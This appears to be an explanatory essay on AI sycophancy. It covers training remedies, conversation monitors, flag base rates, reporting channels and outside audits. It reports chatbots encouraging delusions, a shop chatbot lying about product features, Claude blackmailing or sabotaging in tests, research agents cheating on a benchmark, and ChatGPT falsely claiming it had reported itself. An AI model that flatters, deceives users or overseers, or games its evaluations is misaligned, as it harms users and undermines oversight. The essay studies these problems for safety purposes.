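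Several recent models raised concerns without a special prompt in the tests by Sterna and colleagues and by Aquilina and colleagues. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested chatbots with an invented user who had symptoms of psychosis. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to slow things down. CBS News quotes OpenAI as saying that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5.

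Premise 4 is therefore false as a general claim about chat systems. Developers can train a system to object, and some evidently have. The premise is more accurate for older models and for conversations in which a false belief grows gradually. Most tests of newer models use simulated users, whose delusions are often more obvious than Brooks's were on the first evening, when he was asking about pi.

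A different prompt also helps only if someone tries one. Brooks consulted Gemini because he used it at work and the experts had not replied. Someone who still trusts the first chatbot has less reason to consult another, and opening a new conversation with the first may not be enough. Toner points out that since ChatGPT began drawing on earlier chats, a fresh one is "actually not fresh".

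## Training systems on something other than immediate approval

Rewording a request helps only the users who think to do it, but developers can change what everyone gets by default. They can train a system on a different score, collect ratings later, or teach it from written principles and better examples. They can also intervene while the system is answering, without retraining it, by adjusting its internal activations or hiding from it what the user hopes to hear.

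### Subtracting points for flattery

Training on approval makes flattery more common when flattering replies earn higher scores, so the most direct remedy is to take points away from them. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing flattery. For a given prompt, let F be the average of exp(reward / β) over the flattering replies the starting model would give, and C the same average over the candid ones. The penalty for a flattering reply is

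β × ln(F / C)

where ln is the natural logarithm, which reverses exp. If F is smaller than C, the penalty is zero.

Suppose again that the flattering reply to the inventor scores 1, the candid reply scores 0, and β is 0.5. F is then 7.39 and C is 1, so the penalty is one point. Subtracting it from the flattering reply's score makes the two scores equal, so training leaves flattery at its starting rate of 20% instead of raising it to 65%.

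The formula also works when a few extreme scores decide the outcome. In the earlier example, candid replies always score 1, nine in ten flattering replies score 0, and the tenth, superbly written, scores 4. F is then about 299 and C is 7.39, so the penalty is 1.85 points, which prevents the rise to 91%.

This correction produces the model closest to the result of uncorrected training among those that flatter no more than the starting model. It therefore preserves most of what raters taught the model about other things, but it also preserves the starting model's flattery. The inventor would still hear praise one time in five. In the second example, nearly all of that praise would be superbly written, because the penalty does not change how flattering replies rank against each other.

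Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts in which the user is wrong. This keeps the average rate of flattery from rising, though the rate could still rise on some prompts. Both versions require the developer to know that the user is wrong, which is easy for arithmetic but not for a device that nobody has measured. The developer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. If it misses subtle endorsement, such as leaving out the objections to a plan, training may teach the assistant to endorse users in that way.

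Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested a cruder penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They used a linear probe to find markers of sycophancy inside a reward model and subtracted points for them. Optimising for the new score made several openly available models less sycophantic.

### Rating an answer after its consequences

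Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, kept the ratings but collected them later. In their main experiment, a chatbot advised customers in a simulated shop. The chatbot could see a table of the products' features, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, decided what to buy and chose which of two conversations it preferred. In one version of the training, the customer gave this preference immediately after deciding what to buy, while in the other it first learned whether the product met its requirements.

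The chatbot trained on immediate preferences learned to lie. For example, it told a customer who needed a screen with 8K resolution that two products had it when neither did. As training went on, the simulated customers became more satisfied, but their purchases served them worse, until on average they would have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot trained on later preferences told the same customer that none of the products had 8K resolution.

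The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in these two ways. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirements, and could then return it. The benefit score in the table is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, reaching 1 at the best price.

| Result | Trained on immediate preferences | Trained on later preferences |
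|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. A company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

A language model also simulated the outcomes used in training, and it could have simulated them badly. Liang and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems. If raters have to guess how a purchase will turn out, a chatbot can earn a higher rating by making them too optimistic. If the outcome is simulated without the chatbot's sales talk, the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer, even though the simulation may still be wrong about the product.

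This method suits a shop, where the customer's choice can be checked against a table of features. To judge advice to the inventor, a simulation would have to predict whether the device will work, how long the savings will last and what will happen to the family. If it generally overestimated inventions' chances of success, training would reward the system for encouraging every inventor to resign.

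Training in the shop also did little to reduce sycophancy elsewhere. On a benchmark where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate preferences 0.700, and the one trained on later preferences 0.667. Training on later preferences did more to reduce invented facts.

Simulated users are useful for delayed feedback only if they judge what happens later. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on real conversations to produce a user's private reactions and a rating after every turn. Training an assistant on these ratings worked as well as using a separate language model as judge, and took less than half the computing power. But a simulator that accurately predicts what users think of each reply will also reproduce users' liking for flattery.

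### Training on written principles

Companies can also write down how a system should treat people and train it to behave that way. The section of OpenAI's Model Spec headed "Don't be sycophantic" says the system should give constructive criticism and not be "a sponge that doles out praise". In Claude's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude "should not actively optimize for engagement or reliance". They accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, as when someone asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it.

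These principles apply to cases that a test of factual agreement would miss, such as an inventor who has stopped asking anyone else for advice. Anthropic uses the roughly 20,000-word constitution in both supervised learning and reinforcement learning, as Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss in an episode of *Scaling Laws*. But a model can learn to recite a principle without following it, so the constitution's effect depends on how the company trains the model on it.

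Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of doing this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their tests put Claude in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training. A token is a small piece of text, often a word or part of one.

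| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the AI behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar situations in which it also explains its values (about 30 million) | 3% |
| More of the same (about 85 million) | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million) | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped much more when they included reasons. The researchers also tried choosing examples by their score from the preference model used in Anthropic's training from human feedback, but this worked even worse than choosing examples in which the AI behaved well. The advice conversations were the most efficient, although they resembled the test least. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without that step the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

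In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that such documents can change what a model learns from later examples. Two models trained on identical examples developed different values because they had first been trained on documents about different specifications.

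Kutasov and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, so their results do not show that the same training would make Claude more candid with the inventor. However, as in the inventor's case, the user in the advice conversations has a reasonable goal and a questionable way of reaching it, and the assistant has to discuss both. Training on similar conversations about risky plans would be a natural next experiment.

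### Fixing sycophancy with targeted examples

If a failure is easy to measure, developers can train against it directly. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues found that training on artificial examples made models less likely to repeat a user's opinion. The training worked best when the researchers removed examples about claims the model could not judge, presumably because a model learns little about resisting false claims if it cannot tell which ones are false.

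In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for better training methods. Teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed methods, tested them on small open models and built on each other's results. The agents worked on ten alignment failures, including sycophancy. The researchers defined sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. This definition covers factual sycophancy but not undue praise.

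For sycophancy, the agents trained Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model. In 98% of their methods, they had the model produce non-sycophantic answers and then trained it on those answers. The rules did not allow them to use answers from a stronger model. In follow-up experiments, the complete set-up closed 23% to 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Those figures come from single runs, but they suggest a useful improvement that left most of the problem unsolved.

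The best methods for all ten failures also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had not seen, and on larger models. They beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on every failure the researchers had proposed ideas for. The comparison favoured the agents, which could test and revise about 150 methods for each failure, while each researcher submitted an idea without seeing any results. The agents sometimes cheated. One planned to imitate the sycophancy test in its training data and describe the imitation as something more general. Monitoring flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of those 39 produced a reported result.

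In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data meant to reduce all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version, which had all of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The combined score does not show how much of the improvement was in sycophancy. Anthropic also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which commercial models normally receive.

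Success on one test may not carry over to ordinary use. When agents in the study by Chen and colleagues optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. When they had to find an unusually novel method for sycophancy, the method they found did at least as well as their ordinary ones on the benchmarks but worse in simulated conversations. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5. After Anthropic trained it on situations like those in the blackmail test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

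Jack Lindsey of Anthropic similarly wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model trained to correct false claims about physics may therefore still tell the inventor that resigning is brave. The results from *Teaching Claude Why* suggest that explaining the reasons for good behaviour can improve generalisation.

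### Adjusting activations while the model answers

In activation steering, developers find a pattern of activations (a steering vector) linked to sycophancy and add or subtract it as the model answers. This does not require retraining the model, and developers can choose how strongly to apply the change.

*Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* (2023), an early experiment, used a vector derived from opinion questions. Applying the vector also raised or lowered performance on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Following a user's opinion and repeating a popular falsehood may therefore have something in common inside the model. If so, one adjustment could reduce both, but it could also change other behaviour unintentionally.

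Genadi and colleagues found that many places in a model where probes can detect sycophancy are poor places to reduce it, so the results depend heavily on where developers intervene. Steering could also make models less responsive to reliable corrections, as happened when researchers disabled weights that support sycophancy.

### Hiding what the user hopes to hear

Rephrasing a user's opinion as a question hides the opinion from the system, so the system cannot adapt its answer to it. In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether this reduces sycophancy. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and turned each into statements of varying certainty. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to the questions and statements, and two language models graded the replies for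 sycophancy.

Questions drew almost no sycophancy, while statements drew more, especially when the user claimed to be convinced. The table compares ways of handling statements. Its scores come from a statistical model, and lower scores mean less sycophancy.

| How the system handled the user's statement | Sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Answered it as written | 1.13 |
| Answered with an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
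| Turned it into a question, then answered | 0.16 |
| One model turned it into a question and passed only that to a second model | −0.55 |

Such a system could turn the inventor's "I'm certain my device will halve heating bills" into "Will this device halve heating bills?" This removes the pressure to agree without telling the system to disagree. However, the experiment used single messages about general topics. In a long personal conversation, a good answer often has to address the user's hopes and fears, and a rewritten question could leave them out.

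*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) describes a way of hiding from a model which side of a dispute the user is on. The researchers wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning, and gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model both sides of each. Swapping which side was "mine" and which was "theirs" strongly changed both models' verdicts, usually in the user's favour. The researchers then obtained a neutral verdict from a fresh copy of the same model, which saw people labelled with random letters instead of "me" and "them", and showed that verdict to the original model.

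This reduced sycophancy more than any instruction did, but did not remove it. GPT-4.1 followed the neutral verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not. Christian and Mazor interpret this gap as knowing sycophancy, since the model had the neutral verdict in both cases. The gap is small, but it supports the fourth premise of the pessimistic argument better than most evidence from conversations, where it is hard to tell what a model detected.

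The models rarely asked a fresh copy for a neutral verdict unprompted, and when they did, they often gave it too little information. The method also worked under unusually good conditions, because the model received both sides of every dispute, whereas someone complaining about a partner normally provides only one. If that side omits an important fact, hiding the writer's identity from the model will not supply that fact.

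### How far current models have come

The August 2026 tests by Botas and colleagues suggest that the best models now resist factual sycophancy well when a user openly discusses a doubtful claim, but less well when a request takes the claim for granted. The tests did not cover the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. These may well do better, but the GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that a new version can be worse.

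Progress on social matters is harder to judge. Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on disputes from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, adding a remark that the poster either was or was not in the wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the remark least; on average, it was about 1.3 times as likely to blame the poster when told the poster was in the wrong as when told the opposite. Mistral Large 3 followed it most, at about 3.3 times. When choosing the better of two written answers, even the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 1.8 times as likely to pick an answer the user favoured.

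Those results concern opinions about other people's conduct or writing, so they are weak evidence about praise for the user. Dubois and colleagues graded whole replies, including flattery, and found GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 much less sycophantic than GPT-4o. All three were more sycophantic about hobbies and relationships than about medicine and mental health. The researchers suggest that companies have put stronger safeguards on topics where the stakes are plainly high. An inventor's plan to resign may not look like a high-stakes topic, though resigning could seriously harm the inventor.

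### When a system disagrees too much

A system that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score on a test in which every user was wrong, but it would be useless to an inventor whose device worked. Tests therefore need some users who are right and some who are wrong, and a score that can show excessive disagreement.

Bhalla and Gligorić's score is negative when a model leans away from the user's opinion. The worked examples that reduced sycophancy in most models lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score to −0.37 when the user sounded certain, meaning it was only about 42% as likely to answer "yes" when the user leaned towards yes as when the user leaned towards no. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic also made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagree too much, but made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic.

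Christian and Mazor found the same problem with GPT-4.1, which became significantly biased against the user when told not to favour them. They also warn against relying on averages, because a system that wrongly backs one user and wrongly condemns another may have an average bias of zero even though it has treated both badly.

A model can resist a user's tone and still respond to evidence. Bhalla and Gligorić gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked examples that made it resist mere assertion, and it still changed its answers when they gave it explicit evidence for or against a claim. The inventor needs a system that will change its assessment in response to measurements from ten houses, but not in response to enthusiasm.

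Coldness needs to be measured separately, because a reply can be correct and suitably critical but still unkind. Users complained about flattery in GPT-4o and then about coldness in GPT-5. Companies could ask people to rate a reply's warmth and have independent judges check whether it omitted anything important. A low warmth score would then be a reason to reword the reply without removing the criticism.

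### Training for wellbeing itself

Each of these methods tries to remove a fault that comes with training on approval. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose changing the goal. They argue that companies should offer at least one opt-in mode that they train and test for long-term wellbeing. Users could ask the system to act as a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks with them or a "coach" that challenges them. The coach would briefly justify its objections by citing the evidence or the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it.

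The researchers give the example of a user who keeps asking whether someone they like is losing interest. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer once. Repeated for weeks, it may stop the user from facing the situation, although no single reply looks bad. Developers training a system for wellbeing would have to evaluate the whole series of conversations.

This is difficult because the result appears long after the replies that contributed to it. If the inventor regrets resigning a year later, it is unclear which of several thousand replies should lose points. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of signal, each needing more resources than the last. The first would reward habits in single replies that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. The second would use a model trained to predict from part of a conversation how things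 will turn out. The third would involve following people for days or weeks and favouring the conversations that led to less regret or more clarity.

Any of these scores could be gamed. Suppose a company rewarded its system when users reported being satisfied with their lives a month later. The system might raise its score by helping people live better, but it might also do so by persuading them to expect less, discouraging worthwhile changes that are stressful at first, or convincing the inventor that failure was somebody else's fault. Training would strengthen whichever of these behaviours was associated with high scores. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that optimising a stand-in for wellbeing can produce appealing behaviour that misses the real goal. They propose several separate targets, including truthfulness and the user's control over decisions, with limits on manipulation and unjustified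 agreement. This would make gaming harder, but each target would still need a measure.

A wellbeing score also reflects someone's view of a good life. Anderson and colleagues mention the Satisfaction with Life Scale, on which people judge their own lives, and the PERMA Profiler, which also covers areas such as relationships and accomplishment. An inventor who is anxious and poor but absorbed in work that matters to them could score differently on the two. A company that trained a system on either would be choosing one view of a good life over another, usually without the inventor knowing.

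Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by making the mode optional, telling users what it optimises and letting them overrule it. They admit that labels and default settings would still steer people. An optional mode may also miss many people who need it, since someone who enjoys having every plan praised has little reason to choose a coach. Following people's lives for weeks would also require sensitive information, which the researchers say companies should collect only with consent and keep to a minimum.

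They recommend using follow-up surveys first to evaluate systems, and training on the answers only once there is evidence that the measures are valid. That order seems right, because a survey that hasn't been used in training can reveal that users of a new version are sleeping worse or regretting more decisions. Once the company trains on the survey, a better score may mean only that the system has learned to get better answers.

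## Safeguards outside the model

No amount of training guarantees that a model will notice every harm or admit it. A company can also build protections around the model, which can work even when the model keeps praising the inventor's plan.

### Monitors that read conversations

A monitor is a separate classifier or model that reads conversations and flags problems. Users never see or rate its output, so it is less likely than the chat system to learn to please them. Sharma and colleagues built a two-stage monitor for their research. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In checks against human labels, the first stage kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe problems. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating,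 although this measure counts a severe case rated "moderate" as a success.

OpenAI monitors ChatGPT for signs of crisis. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people respectively. It also estimates that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though the three groups overlap. The inventor, who is wrong about a device but otherwise well, might not be in any of these groups.

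Some dangers become visible only across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In difficult test cases, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so it is hard to tell how many responses were still unsafe. The notes cover only these two dangers, so they would not record financial harm such as the loss of most of the inventor's savings.

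### Why most flags are wrong

Severe cases are rare, so even an accurate monitor mostly flags harmless conversations. About one Claude conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations:

1. About 769 carry the severe risk, and the monitor flags 731 of them.
2. About 999,231 do not, and the monitor flags about 9,990 of them.
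3. Only 731 of roughly 10,720 flags, or about 7%, are right.

OpenAI acknowledges the same difficulty and compares it to testing for a rare disease. The result depends heavily on the rate of false flags:

| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 731 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 731 | 999 | 42% |
| 0.01% | 731 | 100 | 88% |

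A company can reduce false flags by raising the monitor's threshold for flagging a conversation, but the monitor will then miss more real cases. The company can also check each flagged conversation again. If a second check confirmed 90% of the true flags and only 5% of the false ones, 658 true and about 500 false flags would remain, so 57% of the remaining flags would be correct. A second check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, such as mistaking a novelist's dialogue for a delusion.

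False flags also add up for each user. At the 1% rate, someone who has 300 harmless conversations a year would have a 95% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors were independent.

### Choosing a response to a flag

At these error rates, there are about 14 wrong flags for every right one. A response therefore does more good than harm only if it helps each person at risk at least 14 times as much as it hurts each person the monitor flagged by mistake. Asking the inventor whether anyone has measured the savings easily passes this test, because an inventor with good measurements loses only a few seconds. Locking the account or calling a relative probably fails it.

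Ending the conversation can do harm, even if it seems cautious. Morrin and colleagues point to evidence from psychotherapy, where ending treatment early is associated with worse outcomes, and from crisis lines, where a lost connection can interrupt help that was working. None of this evidence comes from chatbots, but it is a reason to test abrupt refusals before assuming they are safe.

A milder response is to pass the conversation to another model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* describes a plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen, and the company has since begun rerouting sensitive conversations. Clinicians who compared replies in difficult mental-health conversations found 39% fewer undesired responses from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Moving a distressed user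 from the older model to the newer one should help, though the comparison did not test the switch. The new model may also receive a long history of agreement from the earlier conversation, and Moore and colleagues found that models responded worse when given more of this kind of history.

OpenAI reserves a more intrusive response for users who have agreed to it. Adults can nominate a friend or relative as a trusted contact (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). If the monitor detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small trained team then aims to review the case in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short notice that includes none of the conversation. The human review should remove many false alarms, but OpenAI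 does not report how many notices are correct.

All of this reduces users' privacy. To find one severe case, the monitor has to process about 1,300 conversations, and if people reviewed every flag, they would read nearly 14 harmless private conversations for each dangerous one. Users who know this may say less, which would deprive them of help and give the monitor less to detect. Companies can limit the intrusion by deleting records quickly and letting staff see a conversation only after a second automated check. But protecting privacy can also hide harm that builds up over many conversations. Sharma and colleagues studied single conversations because privacy rules prevented them from following users across several.

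### Second opinions and fresh starts

Allan Brooks stopped believing in his discovery after describing it to a second chatbot that had not seen the earlier conversation. A company could offer such a second opinion by sending the inventor's plan to another model without the evenings of encouraging conversation that came before it.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested second opinions on software and documents containing 150 planted errors. Reviews by the same model in a fresh session were barely better than reviews in the original conversation, and the difference was not statistically significant. Two fresh-session reviews together found 42.7% of the errors, and replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. The other model may have been a better reviewer, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest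 outside model. A cheap outside model was no better than the original one. The experiment is weak evidence about flattery because nobody in these sessions was hoping for praise.

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, studied conversations in which a user applied pressure by repeatedly insisting on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Shnaidman then tried several ways of undoing the effect. Seven small open models were each tested on two sets of questions, making 14 combinations. The table shows how many of the 14 returned to roughly their original behaviour.

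| Attempted remedy | Combinations restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| The user retracts the claim, the system prompt says to disregard it, or the model checks its own answer | 2–3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| A reconstruction of the facts replaces the conversation | 12 |
| The earlier conversation is gone | 14 |

The last result is almost guaranteed, since the model then sees little more than the original question. The first is more informative because it shows that typing "forget what I said and be honest" is a poor substitute for opening a new conversation. Reliable evidence also raised accuracy, from 37% to 93%, even with the whole history in place. An engineer's measurements might therefore help the inventor more than any instruction to be candid.

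Stored memories can undo the benefit of starting a new conversation. According to *PersistBench* (2026), assistants usually add a fixed set of them to the start of each conversation. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in agreement, including one of 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems and concluded that they may increase sycophancy.

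A company could store the date the inventor's savings will run out but not the inventor's dislike of timid advice. It could also withhold memory from the model when a user asks for a judgement on a plan. Removing memory everywhere would be a mistake, because a monitor needs the full history to detect a decline over months. The monitor could read that history while the model giving a second opinion reads only the plan.

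### Breaks and reminders

9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) reports that ChatGPT has suggested breaks during long sessions since August 2025. OpenAI's later accounts list these reminders among its safeguards but give no separate figures for their effect. California now requires break reminders for minors on companion chatbots. A break may help an inventor who is losing sleep, but it doesn't correct a false belief about the invention.

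Other interruptions might make people think. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six small obstacles by having 24 people do short writing tasks with chatbots. One obstacle made users draft their own answer before the chatbot replied. All six made the tasks slower and more demanding, but also made people feel that the writing was more their own. The researchers rejected long lockouts because these might feel like a punishment. A chat system could ask the inventor to write down the best argument against resigning before it gives its own view, though the experiment did not test anything so personal.

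Reminders that the user is talking to a machine look less promising. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who argue that people attached to chatbots already know they are talking to a machine. Some confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them. Reminding isolated people that their only source of support is not a person could make them feel more alone. Cheng and colleagues' finding that an AI label did not weaken the effect of affirmation supports the argument that reminders may be ineffective. The argument that they may be harmful is plausible but still needs testing.

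### A report that reaches somebody

ChatGPT told Brooks that it had reported itself when it had no means of doing so. A working reporting channel would let the user or the model send a report to a member of staff. The reporting system would then give the user a reference number, because a language model can write "I have reported this" even when no report exists.

Someone also has to act on users' reports of harm. According to Nolan, OpenAI's support staff did not pass Brooks's complaints to the company's Trust & Safety team, although the complaints included excerpts from the conversation and described the psychological harm. Steven Adler, who studied the case, recommends staffing support teams properly and nudging users to end long sessions and start new ones.

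Staff could not read everything a monitor flags. At the error rates above, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce more than a million flags a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 11,000 people working eight-hour days. Staff should review users' complaints first, since severe harm is surely far more common among people who complain than among users in general. But an inventor who is happy with the advice won't complain, so a company needs both complaints and monitoring.

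### Testing before release

Many tests of chat systems grade one reply or a handful. Morrin and colleagues write that newer tests often use five turns, but harmful spirals can last hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Some warning signs, such as the chatbot talking about its relationship with the user, usually appear only after the second turn and then build up. Grading only the final reply also doesn't show when the system began to go along with the user.

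In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six older models whether hotel reviews were genuine. Their average accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.2% after one more message, in which the user disagreed with their answers. Accuracy fell for every model, but the size of the fall is uncertain because the paper's counts of changed answers imply a larger one.

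Morrin and colleagues describe two longer tests that simulate a whole conversation with a vulnerable user. Psychosis-bench uses scripted 12-turn scenarios, and a language model judges whether the chatbot confirms delusions, enables harm or suggests help as the conversation develops. SIM-VAIL combines five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six aims, such as seeking validation or playing down symptoms, in 30 scenarios of up to ten turns. *FIGS* (2026), another ten-turn test, scores sycophancy separately from whether the chatbot validates feelings appropriately, so a model does not lose points for being kind. These tests are still far shorter than Brooks's three weeks, so developers should sometimes run much longer tests to check whether the short ones predict the results.

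Testers can extend Bhalla and Gligorić's comparison from one-word answers to whole conversations. They could write two versions of the inventor's story with identical facts, one in which the inventor is eager to resign and one in which the inventor hopes for a reason to stay. They could then check whether the system mentions the missing measurements in both. A third version, in which an engineer has confirmed the savings, would show whether the system simply discourages everyone.

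Estimating how often rare failures occur takes many tests. A developer would need about 3,900 randomly chosen ordinary conversations without a single failure to be 95% confident that failures occur in fewer than one in 1,300. Testers therefore concentrate on difficult cases, which reveal more failures but do not show how common failures are in everyday use.

A test protects users only if a bad result can stop a release. After withdrawing its sycophantic update in 2025, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or a flawed personality, even when users in A/B tests like the new version. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. The commitment would be easier to check if OpenAI published in advance which test results would block a launch, because a team that sets the limit after seeing the usage figures can choose one that the model meets.

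### Following users after release

Companies already assign users at random to different versions of a chat system. They could keep some users on their assigned versions for several months and, with consent, ask them about sleep, money, friendships and decisions they regret. Random assignment would help separate the chatbot's effect from the troubles that lead people to use it. Dropouts would be a problem, because the users who fared worst may be the least likely to answer.

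To study serious harm, Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians report suspected cases and that patients donate their transcripts. With consent, researchers could link these to hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. Researchers could also run supervised experiments comparing levels of sycophancy or ways of ending a conversation. The records would be extremely sensitive, so the proposal includes removing identifying details and restricting access to secure research environments.

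Real outcomes are also the best answer to the objection that simulated users are unrealistic. A simulated user will not lose a job or stop answering a friend's calls. A developer can still find faults worth fixing when a model fails with simulated users, but learns much less when it passes, until records from real people show that passing predicts fewer harms.

### Who checks the company

The company that profits from a model's use also monitors that use, defines harm and decides what to publish. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that responses falling short of its standards had become 65–80% less common across several mental-health areas, but it wrote the standards and made the measurements itself. The clinicians it consulted agreed with one another about which responses were acceptable only 71–77% of the time. The improvement may still be real. Companies also publish unflattering findings,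 such as Anthropic's evidence that users rated potentially disempowering conversations above average, but outsiders cannot easily tell what a company has left out.

An outside auditor could check the monitor, though reading a random sample of conversations would be a slow way to find its mistakes. In the example above, the monitor misses about 38 severe cases among 989,000 unflagged conversations, so an auditor would have to read roughly 26,000 of them to find one. It would be faster to plant simulated conversations with known dangers and count how many the monitor flags. The auditor could also submit a test complaint to see whether a person answers it, and compare the company's release decisions with its own test results.

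Independent researchers also need data from real users. Moore and colleagues learned a great deal from the chat logs of 19 people, but those people had come forward because they had been harmed. If companies invited a random sample of users to share their conversations and answer follow-up questions, researchers could begin to estimate how many users are harmed, including those who never complain.
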